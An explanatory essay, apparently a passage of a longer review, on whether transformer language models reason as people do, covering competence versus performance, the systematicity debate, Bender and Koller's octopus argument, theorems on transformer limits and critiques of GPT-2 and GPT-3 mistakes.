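# Do transformer language models reason as people do? The disputed evidence from mistakes and adversarial tests

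## What it would mean for a language model to reason as people do

A language model is a neural network, a large system of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer. These models write fluent prose and solve problems that would take a person some thought, but they also make mistakes that hardly any person would make. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) mentions machines that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail to add up seven ones.

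Researchers disagree about what such mistakes show. Some conclude that the models do not grasp meaning, have no common sense or cannot reason at all. Others answer that critics pick out the failures, that the tests measure something besides reasoning, or that people fail too. Researchers often confuse whether language models can reason with whether they reason as people do. A model could reason well but quite differently from a person.

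A model's fluency makes both questions harder to answer. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) warns against assuming that a model that is good at language is also good at thought, or that one that is bad at thought is also bad at language. Part of its evidence comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Since people can still reason after losing language, the quality of a model's prose is weak evidence about its reasoning.

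### How a language model produces an answer

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. "Highest", to take an example from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, becomes "high" and "est". Each token corresponds to a list of numbers, and the network does arithmetic on these lists. From the tokens so far it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, where the upright bar means "given":

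P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Training on this task needs no human labels, because the right answer is the token that came next in the text. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program adjusts the numbers in the network, called parameters, to make the error a little smaller, and for a modern model it repeats this over trillions of tokens. This stage is called pretraining.

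The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, a step that brings information from other tokens to the current one. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. As a result, the numbers for "bank" differ between a sentence about a swimmer on a river bank and one about withdrawing money. A smaller network then processes each token's numbers separately and passes the results to the next layer. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

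The outline describes what training rewards but not which computations the network has learned to perform in order to predict well, so it doesn't settle whether the network reasons.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text rather than to answer questions, so developers train it further. They fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers. Then they have people or another model judge which of several answers is better, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. For mathematics and code, they can also use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model produces many answers, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely.

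A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its layers. Writing out the steps helps because they become input that later passes can build on, much as a pupil builds on written working. A reasoning model is a language model with further training in writing a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The same reasoning model can fail a problem when it has room for only a few steps and solve it when it has room for more, so a reported mistake is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of model made it and how much it could write.

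### Three senses of "humanlike"

Reasoning has no agreed definition, but a workable one is drawing a conclusion from given information by a method that also works on new cases. "Humanlike" is harder to define. It can mean that a model resembles people in its answers, in its pattern of errors (which items it tends to get wrong, and how), or in the mechanism that produces both.

Two pupils, Ana and Ben, can both add. Ana works in columns from the right and carries. Ben rounds and then corrects, so for 47 + 38 he adds 40 to get 87, then takes off 2. Both write 85, though they use different mechanisms. They also make different errors when they are tired. Ana forgets to carry and writes 75, while Ben forgets to correct and writes 87. On 52 + 36 there is nothing to carry, so only Ben's error is possible.

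Now suppose Ben counts on instead: 57, 67, 77, and then eight more ones. He tends to lose the new ten as he passes 80 and finish on 75. He makes mistakes on the same sums as Ana and gives the same wrong answer, but his method is different. If he gets half of those sums wrong and she gets one in twenty wrong, they share a pattern of errors but often give different answers. Or suppose Ben learns Ana's column method but has memorised 7 + 8 as 16. The mechanism is now the same, but he writes 86 where she writes 85, and his mistakes cluster on sums with a 7 above an 8.

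Ben can add even though he rounds instead of carrying. Millière and Rathkopf make the same point about models. A network that has learned a general algorithm for addition is competent at addition even if people use a different algorithm, but a network that looks up memorised sums is not, because it cannot answer new ones. On this view, a system could reason without being humanlike in any of the three senses. It might use a method unlike ours to solve exactly those problems that people get wrong. Some critics would object that reasoning requires symbolic processing, which means applying general rules to variables that can stand for any member of a class.

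Matching answers are also easy to overrate, because two accurate systems will often agree by chance. If each gets 90% of items right and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. An observed agreement of 91% would be only halfway between that and perfect agreement. Similar scores are therefore a poor guide to whether two systems have difficulty with the same items.

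### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in particular situations. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Because of limited memory, distraction and slips, what people say doesn't always reflect what they know. In Firestone's example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

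Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without referring to knowledge, because attributing knowledge to a machine assumes part of what is in dispute. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating or an anxious student fails one despite knowing the material.

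Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to work out whether a failure shows a missing ability or has some other cause, and Firestone draws on two of their cases. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare for measurably longer at an object that floats without support. This suggests that they expected it to fall and that they drop toys because of poor motor control. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, and the shape of their vocal tract might explain that, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since the vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was much better evidence of a missing ability. Excuses for language models' failures are also hypotheses that need to be tested.

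The most common such excuse is an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, illustrate the idea with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the same sum into a word problem changes the auxiliary demands on the pupil.

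Hu and Frank then measured the effect in 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, for example, they either asked the model in words which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The models generally did better when probabilities were checked, even though both methods tested the same grammar. In three of the four domains (grammar, word prediction and analogies), the gap between the more and the less demanding test shrank reliably as models grew. In the fourth, a set of trap puzzles, the change with size was not statistically significant, and in some model families the gap hardly changed. So the excuse is best supported for small models. All 13 were also base models, with no training after pretraining, so these results don't establish how large the gap is in a leading model of 2026.

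Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run its internal calculation for more or fewer rounds before it answers. In one test item, someone puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to fill in what that was. The same model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

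Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model tested on those items is like a student who has already seen the exam. Pretraining text can cover a considerable part of the internet, and companies often do not disclose their sources, so outsiders can seldom rule contamination out. Van Duijn and colleagues note that some benchmark makers keep part of their questions private for this reason. Contamination mostly casts doubt on claims that a model has an ability, though it can also cause failures when a question resembles a familiar one but needs a different answer.

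### From an error to a missing ability

The argument that critics build on a mistake usually has this form:

1. The model fails an easy item.
2. Anyone with the ability would pass that item. (This is the disputed premise.)
3. So the model lacks the ability.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. Premise 1 is settled once someone has checked that the failure repeats, but premise 2 is doubtful. Millière and Rathkopf regard the assumption that failure always indicates a missing competence as a form of anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging models by human standards without justifying those standards. Taken literally, the premise is false even of people, as the example of the anxious student shows.

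A critic can adopt the weaker premise that anyone with the ability would usually pass. The strength of the evidence from a failure then depends on how often systems with the ability fail and how often systems without it fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that systems with the ability fail the item 5% of the time and systems without it fail 70% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by 14. If the item also makes demands unrelated to the ability, and these raise the failure rate of able systems to 40% while the other rate stays at 70%, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.75.

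Each kind of evidence in the dispute tests premise 2. Giving the same items to people shows whether those who clearly have the ability pass. Removing a task demand suspected of causing a failure shows whether the failure goes away. A model that solves a hard new problem and then misses an easy one is a possible counterexample, if both problems call on the same ability. Researchers who study a network's internals look for the ability itself, regardless of the output.

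If people reliably pass an item that a model reliably fails, then the model's pattern of errors is not humanlike, at least on that item. This conclusion does not depend on premise 2. It is evidence about the second question, whether models reason as people do, but it does not settle whether they can reason.

Many of the best-known failures come from adversarial inputs, chosen or built because they were likely to make a model fail. Some alter the wording, numbers or conditions of a known problem to test whether the model's answer changes as it should. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' performance fell, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's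 group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly without tools. Both sides agree that performance dropped, but they disagree about whether the alteration added an auxiliary demand.

A trap question has an intuitive answer that is wrong. In one that Hu and Frank used, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer is that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. People make such mistakes too, so a wrong answer can be humanlike. The larger models in the study strongly preferred the intuitive answer to the correct one. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but they most preferred atypical answers that were neither.

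The remaining sort of input is meaningless to people but still has a definite effect on a model. Firestone's examples come from vision, where image classifiers labelled patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The equivalent for a language model is a string of characters that no reader could understand but that changes what the model writes. Premise 2 hardly applies to these inputs, because there is often no correct response that an able person would give. They are more directly relevant to mechanism, since they suggest that a network responds to features that people do not use. Even that inference needs care, because the image classifiers had to pick a label from a fixed list and could not answer that the picture was only noise.

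## Theoretical arguments about symbols and meaning

The belief that neural networks lack symbols goes back to a 1980s dispute about the human mind. Classical theorists held that thinking resembles running a computer program. In their view, the mind stores structured expressions, somewhat like sentences, and applies rules to them according to their structure. Connectionists instead proposed a network of simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives and passes on a result. Such a network stores what it has learned as numbers, which are the strengths of its connections. No sentences or rules are visible in those numbers, and both camps tended to assume that the network contained none.

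Computer scientists were similarly divided. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) traces one approach to Claude Shannon, who by 1951 was predicting the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. Chomsky's work inspired the rival approach, in which programmers wrote grammatical rules by hand. Rule-based systems dominated in the 1960s and 1970s, but they were laborious to write and broke easily. Language models descend from Shannon's approach, so they faced an old suspicion that a statistical model can imitate a grammar's output but cannot be a grammar.

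### The argument from systematicity

The classical side's best-known argument comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". But someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might know the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers' knowledge of their language never has gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity.

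They explained it by supposing that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and "loves" is a verb that goes between two noun phrases, one pattern yields four sentences, including "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". Anyone who masters the pattern can understand all four. Thoughts seem to be systematic too, since people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They concluded that thoughts must also have parts that the mind can rearrange. Building the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement is called compositionality. A network that used one unit to represent John loving the girl, and an unrelated unit to represent the girl loving John, could easily have one thought and lack the other.

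Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic if its units were used to build a classical symbol system, much as engineers build computers out of transistors. They argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* puts this as a dilemma for connectionists: a network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing symbols is no alternative to the classical theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that structure was the wrong thing to argue about, because connectionists had repeatedly tried to build structured representations into their networks.

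Fodor and Pylyshyn's concession about hardware applies to language models. If a trained transformer contained parts that it recombined by rule, it would be a symbol system by their standard, even if its developers didn't intend it to be one. Their argument is therefore no reason to expect a particular model to fail. At most, researchers can use it to decide what to look for inside a model that reliably succeeds.

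### Rules, variables and the past tense

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for symbolic processing in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). One of his examples of a rule with a variable is the regular English past tense, which adds "-ed" to a verb stem X. Because X can be any stem, speakers can apply the rule to a verb they have just made up, as in "out-Gorbacheved Gorbachev".

The past tense had become the main test case in 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to turn the sounds of a verb stem into the sounds of its past form. It learned several hundred verbs and handled some new ones, with no explicit rule. Critics looked at its mistakes. Networks of that period tended to produce blends such as "ated", which add the regular ending to the irregular form. Children say "ated" too, but they also say "eated", which applies the regular rule to an exceptional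 verb, so the two patterns of error partly overlap. The critics objected partly that the network gave the wrong explanation of why children produce blends. Their criticism was an early attempt to judge a network by its pattern of errors as well as its score.

Marcus also had a mathematical explanation for why simple networks failed to extend rules. Suppose a network must learn to copy four-digit binary numbers, with a separate input unit and output unit for each digit, and training includes only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 0010 → 0010 and 1100 → 1100 expect 1111 → 1111. The network answers 1110. Its training rule adjusts each connection by this amount:

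change = −(learning rate) × (error signal at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

The last input unit always has activity 0 during training, so the connections leading from it never change, and the last output unit learns only to stay at 0. Each digit has its own connections, so what the network learned about the other three digits doesn't help. A transformer instead applies the same parameters at every position in a text, though a version of the problem remains for tokens that never occur in training.

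Marcus compared 21 networks proposed as models of the past tense and found that the more closely a network implemented a rule plus a memory for exceptions, the better it did. Some of the networks' builders had included the rule unintentionally. Because a network can implement rules, he concluded that psychologists should ask which design features let it do so, rather than choose between rules and networks. Connectionists disagreed. They argued that children acquire the past-tense ending gradually, and that a verb's sound and meaning affect regular and irregular forms alike, as one would expect from a single mechanism without rules.

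### Marcus and Pinker on GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to predict the text of eight million web pages. It wrote far more fluently than any network in Marcus's survey, but it did not convince him or Pinker.

In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis (2019) objected to deep learning in general, meaning networks with many layers. They argued that such networks lack compositionality and have only isolated features "without any structure". In the sentence "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth", the parts refer to two bodies and a length, and their arrangement asserts that the length is the distance between the bodies. Marcus and Davis thought that deep learning had no direct way of combining parts in this way.

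To support the point, they gave Google Translate this sentence in August 2018: "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays." The French translation used the verb for a machine that functions, as if the telephone worked on Sundays. By March 2019 the program translated the sentence correctly, but it made the mistake again when they left off the full stop. This is good evidence that one program did not reliably connect a verb to its subject, but much weaker evidence about what networks in general can learn. Marcus repeated the general claim against GPT-2 in September 2019.

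*The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), an article in *The New Yorker*, reported two objections by Pinker to GPT-2. He wrote that the model would not retain how a phrase had begun, and so would not consistently make the later words agree with the earlier ones. He added that real language expresses ideas, with a speaker turning a meaning and an intention into words and a listener working back from the words to the meaning and intention. Marcus, also a critic of GPT-2, soon described its sentences as almost always grammatical, which counts against Pinker's prediction about agreement. GPT-2 did lose coherence over longer passages, which fits Pinker's wider complaint.

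In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), Marcus disputed a claim by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus argued that people constantly understand words they did not predict. Shakespeare's audience may not have expected him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they could understand the comparison. GPT-2 could predict that a number came next, yet give the total as five when someone added one trophy to two.

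The Shakespeare example shows that one can understand without predicting well. Sutskever claimed the converse, that predicting well enough implies understanding, so the example does not refute him. A model would need some way of keeping count to put "three" first in the trophy sentence and the right number first in countless sentences like it. GPT-2's errors are evidence that it had not acquired one, but they do not establish that training on prediction could never produce one.

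### The reply from fluency

In late 2019, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, an AI researcher, answered Marcus and Pinker with a dilemma about GPT-2, which writes long, well-formed sentences in many styles. If such writing requires compositionality, then GPT-2's architecture implements it, even though this isn't visible in the design, and Marcus himself had argued in 2001 that symbols hidden in this way still count. If such writing doesn't require compositionality, then a machine can do much of what linguists consider essential to language without it, which would have astonished scholars in 2001. Either way, nostalgebraist concluded, researchers have learned something important about language and the mind, and psycholinguists should have been excited.

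One commenter objected that GPT-2 didn't need compositionality because its sentences did not have to be true. It could write a fluent sentence about how many legs a dog has and get the number wrong. Nostalgebraist agreed that compositionality, strictly defined, concerns meanings, and that a model of words alone does not need it. But on that reading the objection would apply to every property of meaning, and it would not apply to networks that connect words with things, such as those that caption pictures. Nostalgebraist had understood Marcus to claim that networks cannot represent hierarchical structure at all. Good syntax is evidence against that claim, since Marcus and most linguists think syntax needs such structure.

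The dilemma is sound, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-2 could reason, or whether it produced sentences as people do. Nostalgebraist had found GPT-2's results on the "wug test" equivocal. In this classic test, a child sees a made-up creature called a wug and has to give the plural. A system that can imitate Nabokov but can't reliably produce "wugs" has an odd set of abilities by human standards. Nostalgebraist compared it to something that can run but not walk.

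About a year later, nostalgebraist reviewed the essay and withdrew its suggestion that the transformer's structure was specially suited to language and might even reveal something about the brain. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 had made the special suitability much less plausible. After the first, nostalgebraist thought that an older type of network might do as well if given far more data and computation. The second found that transformers behaved similarly on images, video and mathematics. The transformer now looked like a good default design for the computers of the day.

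Nostalgebraist also admitted overstating how far the field had followed Marcus's 2001 advice. Marcus had wanted designers to build in a good deal of human knowledge about language, and nobody had done this with the transformer. Nostalgebraist thought the appealing irony of Marcus rejecting his own idea might explain the mistake. The dilemma does not depend on either of these claims, and nostalgebraist continued to hold that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) have since taken a similar view in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, arguing that the success of language models challenges several old assumptions about neural networks.

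Linguists had a good reason to doubt that the models learn as people do. *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (Katzir, 2023) uses a rule that English-speaking children master. One can say "the book that Ann wrote and Ben reviewed", but not "the book that Ann wrote and Ben reviewed the film", because if one of the joined clauses has a gap, the other must have one too. GPT-4 preferred a sentence that broke the rule. Katzir added that a later model's success would not change his conclusion, because children learn the rule from far less language.

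That makes the argument hard to answer with a better chatbot, but researchers can test it by training models on less text. Millière reviews experiments in which models learned hierarchical syntax from amounts of text that a child might plausibly encounter. These experiments do not cover every rule that linguists care about, and Katzir's are among those missing. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that the models do not replace linguistic theory but can serve as working examples of how a learner might pick up grammar from use.

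### Whether text can supply meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn what its symbols stand for, however well it arranges them. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They reasoned that text contains only the expressions, so a model trained on it has nothing from which to learn what speakers intend.

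Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and, with no knowledge of English or of life on land, learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander reports an attack by an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not give useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

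The octopus's failure to help with the bear applies poorly to real models. The octopus has only overheard two people chatting, while a language model has read a great deal about bears and sticks and can therefore give sensible advice in such an emergency. The dispute is about whether the model would mean anything by that advice. Marcus rejected the idea that text alone is too little. He pointed to the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which readers understand without pictures. But those readers already know what babies and shoes are, so the story is a poor test of whether anyone could learn meanings from text alone.

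The distributional hypothesis gives a better reason to think that text carries some meaning. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Millière describes how a 2013 program named Word2Vec applied this idea by learning a list of numbers for each word as it predicted words from their neighbours. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a result closest to the numbers for "queen", so the program had recovered a relation among four concepts from text alone.

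In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill favour the theory that a concept gets its meaning largely from how it connects to other concepts. "Unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns to point at. On this theory, a model has captured an important part of meaning if its internal states stand in the right relations to one another. Piantadosi and Hill argue that finding this out requires examining the internal states, not just the training data or architecture. If they are right, Bender and Koller cannot conclude that a model lacks meaning just because it was trained only on text.

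The relations between words in text may constrain concepts tightly but not completely, much as a complete table of distances between towns determines the shape of a map but not which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in English passages with nonsense and found that language models could often recover the sense. For example, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair". The structure of language evidently carries more information about meaning than one might guess. However, the models had already learned ordinary English, so the experiment does not show how they could first acquire a link between the word "chair" and actual chairs.

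In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Murphy (2021) found that the models of the time predicted fairly well which words people consider similar, but fell short of human word meaning in many other respects. They found the models too dependent on patterns in text, whereas people also use words to describe what they see and to get what they want.

Bender and Koller's argument was about training on text alone. They accepted that computer code accompanied by tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, gives a learner more than form alone, provided the learner can recognise the tests as tests. Many current models also learn from images, or from programs that run their code and grade the results, so the argument applies to them less directly.

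Even if a model's words referred to nothing, it might still be able to reason. Anyone can conclude from "every wug is a dax" and "no dax is a fep" that no wug is a fep, without knowing what those words refer to. The octopus thought experiment is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that models understand the world as people do than to the claim that they can draw valid conclusions.

### Theorems about transformers

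Some limits on transformers have been proved mathematically. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied what a transformer can compute in a single pass, whatever its parameter values. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all the tokens in a layer at once, so it can perform only a fixed number of consecutive steps, however long the input. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, to about 16 bits for 65,000 tokens. They proved that circuits of fixed depth, built from gates that count their inputs, can compute anything such a transformer can in one pass. The problems these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

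Deriving a concrete failure from this requires the conjecture that some problems which look inherently sequential lie outside TC⁰. Imagine five cups with a ball under one of them, and a list of swaps: cup 2 with cup 5, cup 1 with cup 3, and so on. If the conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can find the ball in one pass for lists of every length. The limit may matter only for long lists, though. One can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a deep network could in principle handle quite a long one.

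Writing out steps changes the picture. Merrill and Sabharwal showed how much in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), for slightly idealised transformers and an input of n tokens:

- With a number of steps proportional to log n, a transformer gains little.
- With a number proportional to n, it can solve problems like the five cups. It only has to write down where the ball is after each swap.
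- With a number that may grow like any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that also grows like a fixed power of n.

The upper limit applies to every trained model that meets the assumptions, because training does not add layers to a network. A model that must answer a sequential problem immediately will therefore fail once the problem is long enough. The positive results are weaker in practice because they establish only that parameters for carrying out a procedure exist, and training might never find them.

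The positive results still matter a good deal to the dispute about symbols. Programs that apply explicit rules to variables are ordinary computer programs, and many run in polynomial time. A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle do the same work, so its architecture does not rule out symbolic processing. Experiments, including searches for symbol-like circuits inside trained models, are needed to find out whether those models do anything similar.

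The theorems also weaken another of Katzir's arguments. People often misread a sentence such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" but get it right on a second attempt. Katzir argued that a language model's mistakes, unlike these, always reflect its competence, because extra time doesn't help it. That was a fair description of models that had to answer immediately, but a model that can write out its steps can benefit from extra time.

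## Published lists of mistakes

The simplest way to test a language model is to type in a prompt and publish the reply if it is obviously wrong. This takes almost no effort, and readers can see the mistake for themselves. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis produced the best-known early collection in August 2020 by testing GPT-3, which OpenAI had described that May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but it was still a base model that continued whatever text it received.

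### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories. In one, someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a host's dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. In a third, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit.

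The article printed six such failures. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned which words go with which other words, but nothing about the world. They thought it wrote about death because phrases about death often follow stories in which a thirsty person drinks something they can't smell. They accepted that its syntax was perfectly fluent but faulted its grasp of meaning. Nostalgebraist's dilemma about GPT-2 also starts from fluent syntax.

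Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published the full log of 157 tests. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. The tests used about 80 different prompts, most of them at two settings. Marcus and Davis scored 71 of the continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

They wrote the prompts to be hard. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game handled sensibly, without recording which ones. They therefore called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark. The article linked to the log but did not mention the screening. The failures are real, but they can't show how often GPT-3 failed.

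The log also makes some of the printed failures seem weaker as evidence, because GPT-3 failed at one setting and succeeded at the other. The two settings differed mainly in temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. GPT-3 had the host saw through the door at temperature 0, but at the higher temperature it had the host take the table apart, an answer that Marcus and Davis scored as a success. In another of the six stories, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 continued that story with the history of a cremation association at the higher temperature and gave an acceptable answer at 0.

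Some of the scoring is debatable too. In one test story, a restaurant forgot to bring a diner a spoon for the soup, and GPT-3 had the diner ask to share a neighbour's. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

One comparison in the log supports Marcus and Davis's explanation better than any single mistake does. They ran the cranberry juice story with bleach, suntan lotion, lubricant and grape juice. At temperature 0, the model's continuations put the drinker in hospital after each of the first three and had the drinker die from the grape juice. Marcus and Davis scored the first three as successes, but a model that responded to the story's form and ignored the liquid could have produced all four endings.

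GPT-3's continuations were not always so shallow. In one long prompt, a hotel keeper tells a guest that if he reaches Gloucester, the town with the huge Masonic lodge, he has gone too far. Later the guest sees a granite building with a sign for the Order of the Masons. GPT-3 continued that he was in Gloucester and had gone too far. It is hard to see how common phrases alone could explain that. GPT-3 also declared a photograph of several artists a fake after reading that one died in 1918 and another was born in 1928. Marcus and Davis rightly warned against concluding from this that it had compared the dates, and the same caution applies to drawing conclusions from one bad continuation.

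### What a failed prompt can establish

Marcus and Davis themselves found a way to get the right answer about the grape juice. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and asked it to choose between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". It chose the safe one. They gave the result little weight because a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) drew the opposite lesson from cases like this, in a rule that many defenders of the models have since repeated: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Sampling here means having the model write continuations and reading them. Gwern compared it to giving a child an IQ test. A child is unlikely to do very well by accident, but can easily do badly if frightened, bored or not fluent in the language. Gwern therefore asked whether any prompt works,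 and held that critics should rule out the ordinary causes of failure before they blame the model. For example, the prompt may read like the start of a joke, the division of text into tokens may hide the letters or digits that matter, or the problem may need more steps than the model can take in one pass.

Temperature is another ordinary cause of mistakes. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how a model can fail every time at temperature 0 on a question it would nearly always get right under a better procedure. In an example with invented figures, the most probable first word has a 30% probability and leads to a mistake, while the other 70% is spread over dozens of first words that all lead to good answers. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable word, so it makes the mistake every time. Raising the temperature fixes this but sometimes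 spoils a good answer with an unlucky token.

Gwern also objected to the use of AI Dungeon for screening. Its developers had tuned their model on adventure stories and set it up to be entertaining, so the game's failures were a poor guide to GPT-3's. About half of the prompts that had failed in the game succeeded when Summers-Stay gave them to GPT-3 itself.

Taken literally, though, both halves of the rule are wrong. A right answer doesn't prove that a model has an ability if it could have guessed the answer. The reworded grape juice question gave GPT-3 only two options, so a random guess would have been right half the time. Repeated attempts make a lucky answer more likely. If a guesser gets a question right one time in ten, the chance of at least one right answer in twenty tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A tester who keeps rewording the prompt until the answer is correct is supplying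 some of the knowledge. A model may also have memorised the answer.

Even a repeatable success can come from an ability other than the one being tested. A user of the forum LessWrong reported that GPT-3 could often tell nonsensical questions from meaningful ones if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating unusual questions from ordinary ones. Sensible questions about odd subjects would help distinguish the two abilities.

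If a better prompt might always exist, no number of failures could be evidence that a model lacks an ability. Gwern was more reasonable in practice. In a test of parity, where the answer is 0 or 1 depending on whether a count is even or odd, Gwern looked at the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two answers. They stayed close to 50:50 however many worked examples the prompt contained, and Gwern concluded that the model was not learning the task from the examples at all. Failure across many reasonable prompts, with the right answer no more probable than chance, is good evidence of a missing ability, and much stronger evidence than a single strange continuation.

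The rule also doesn't help someone who has to rely on the answers. A model that answers correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another may have the competence and still be useless for advice about mixing drinks. Marcus and Davis's warning not to trust GPT-3 needed much less evidence than their claim that it understood nothing.

### Retests of the same items

Marcus had published a similar list for GPT-2 in The Gradient, including a problem about counting trophies that GPT-2 got wrong. When GPT-3 appeared, users tried the old items on it and got much better answers. One user presented them as an interview with Stephen Hawking. GPT-3 had "Hawking" say that three plates with one cookie each made eight cookies, then wrote the interviewer's next line, which corrected the answer to three. Because the model was writing a scene, one character's mistake was a poor measure of what it could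 work out.

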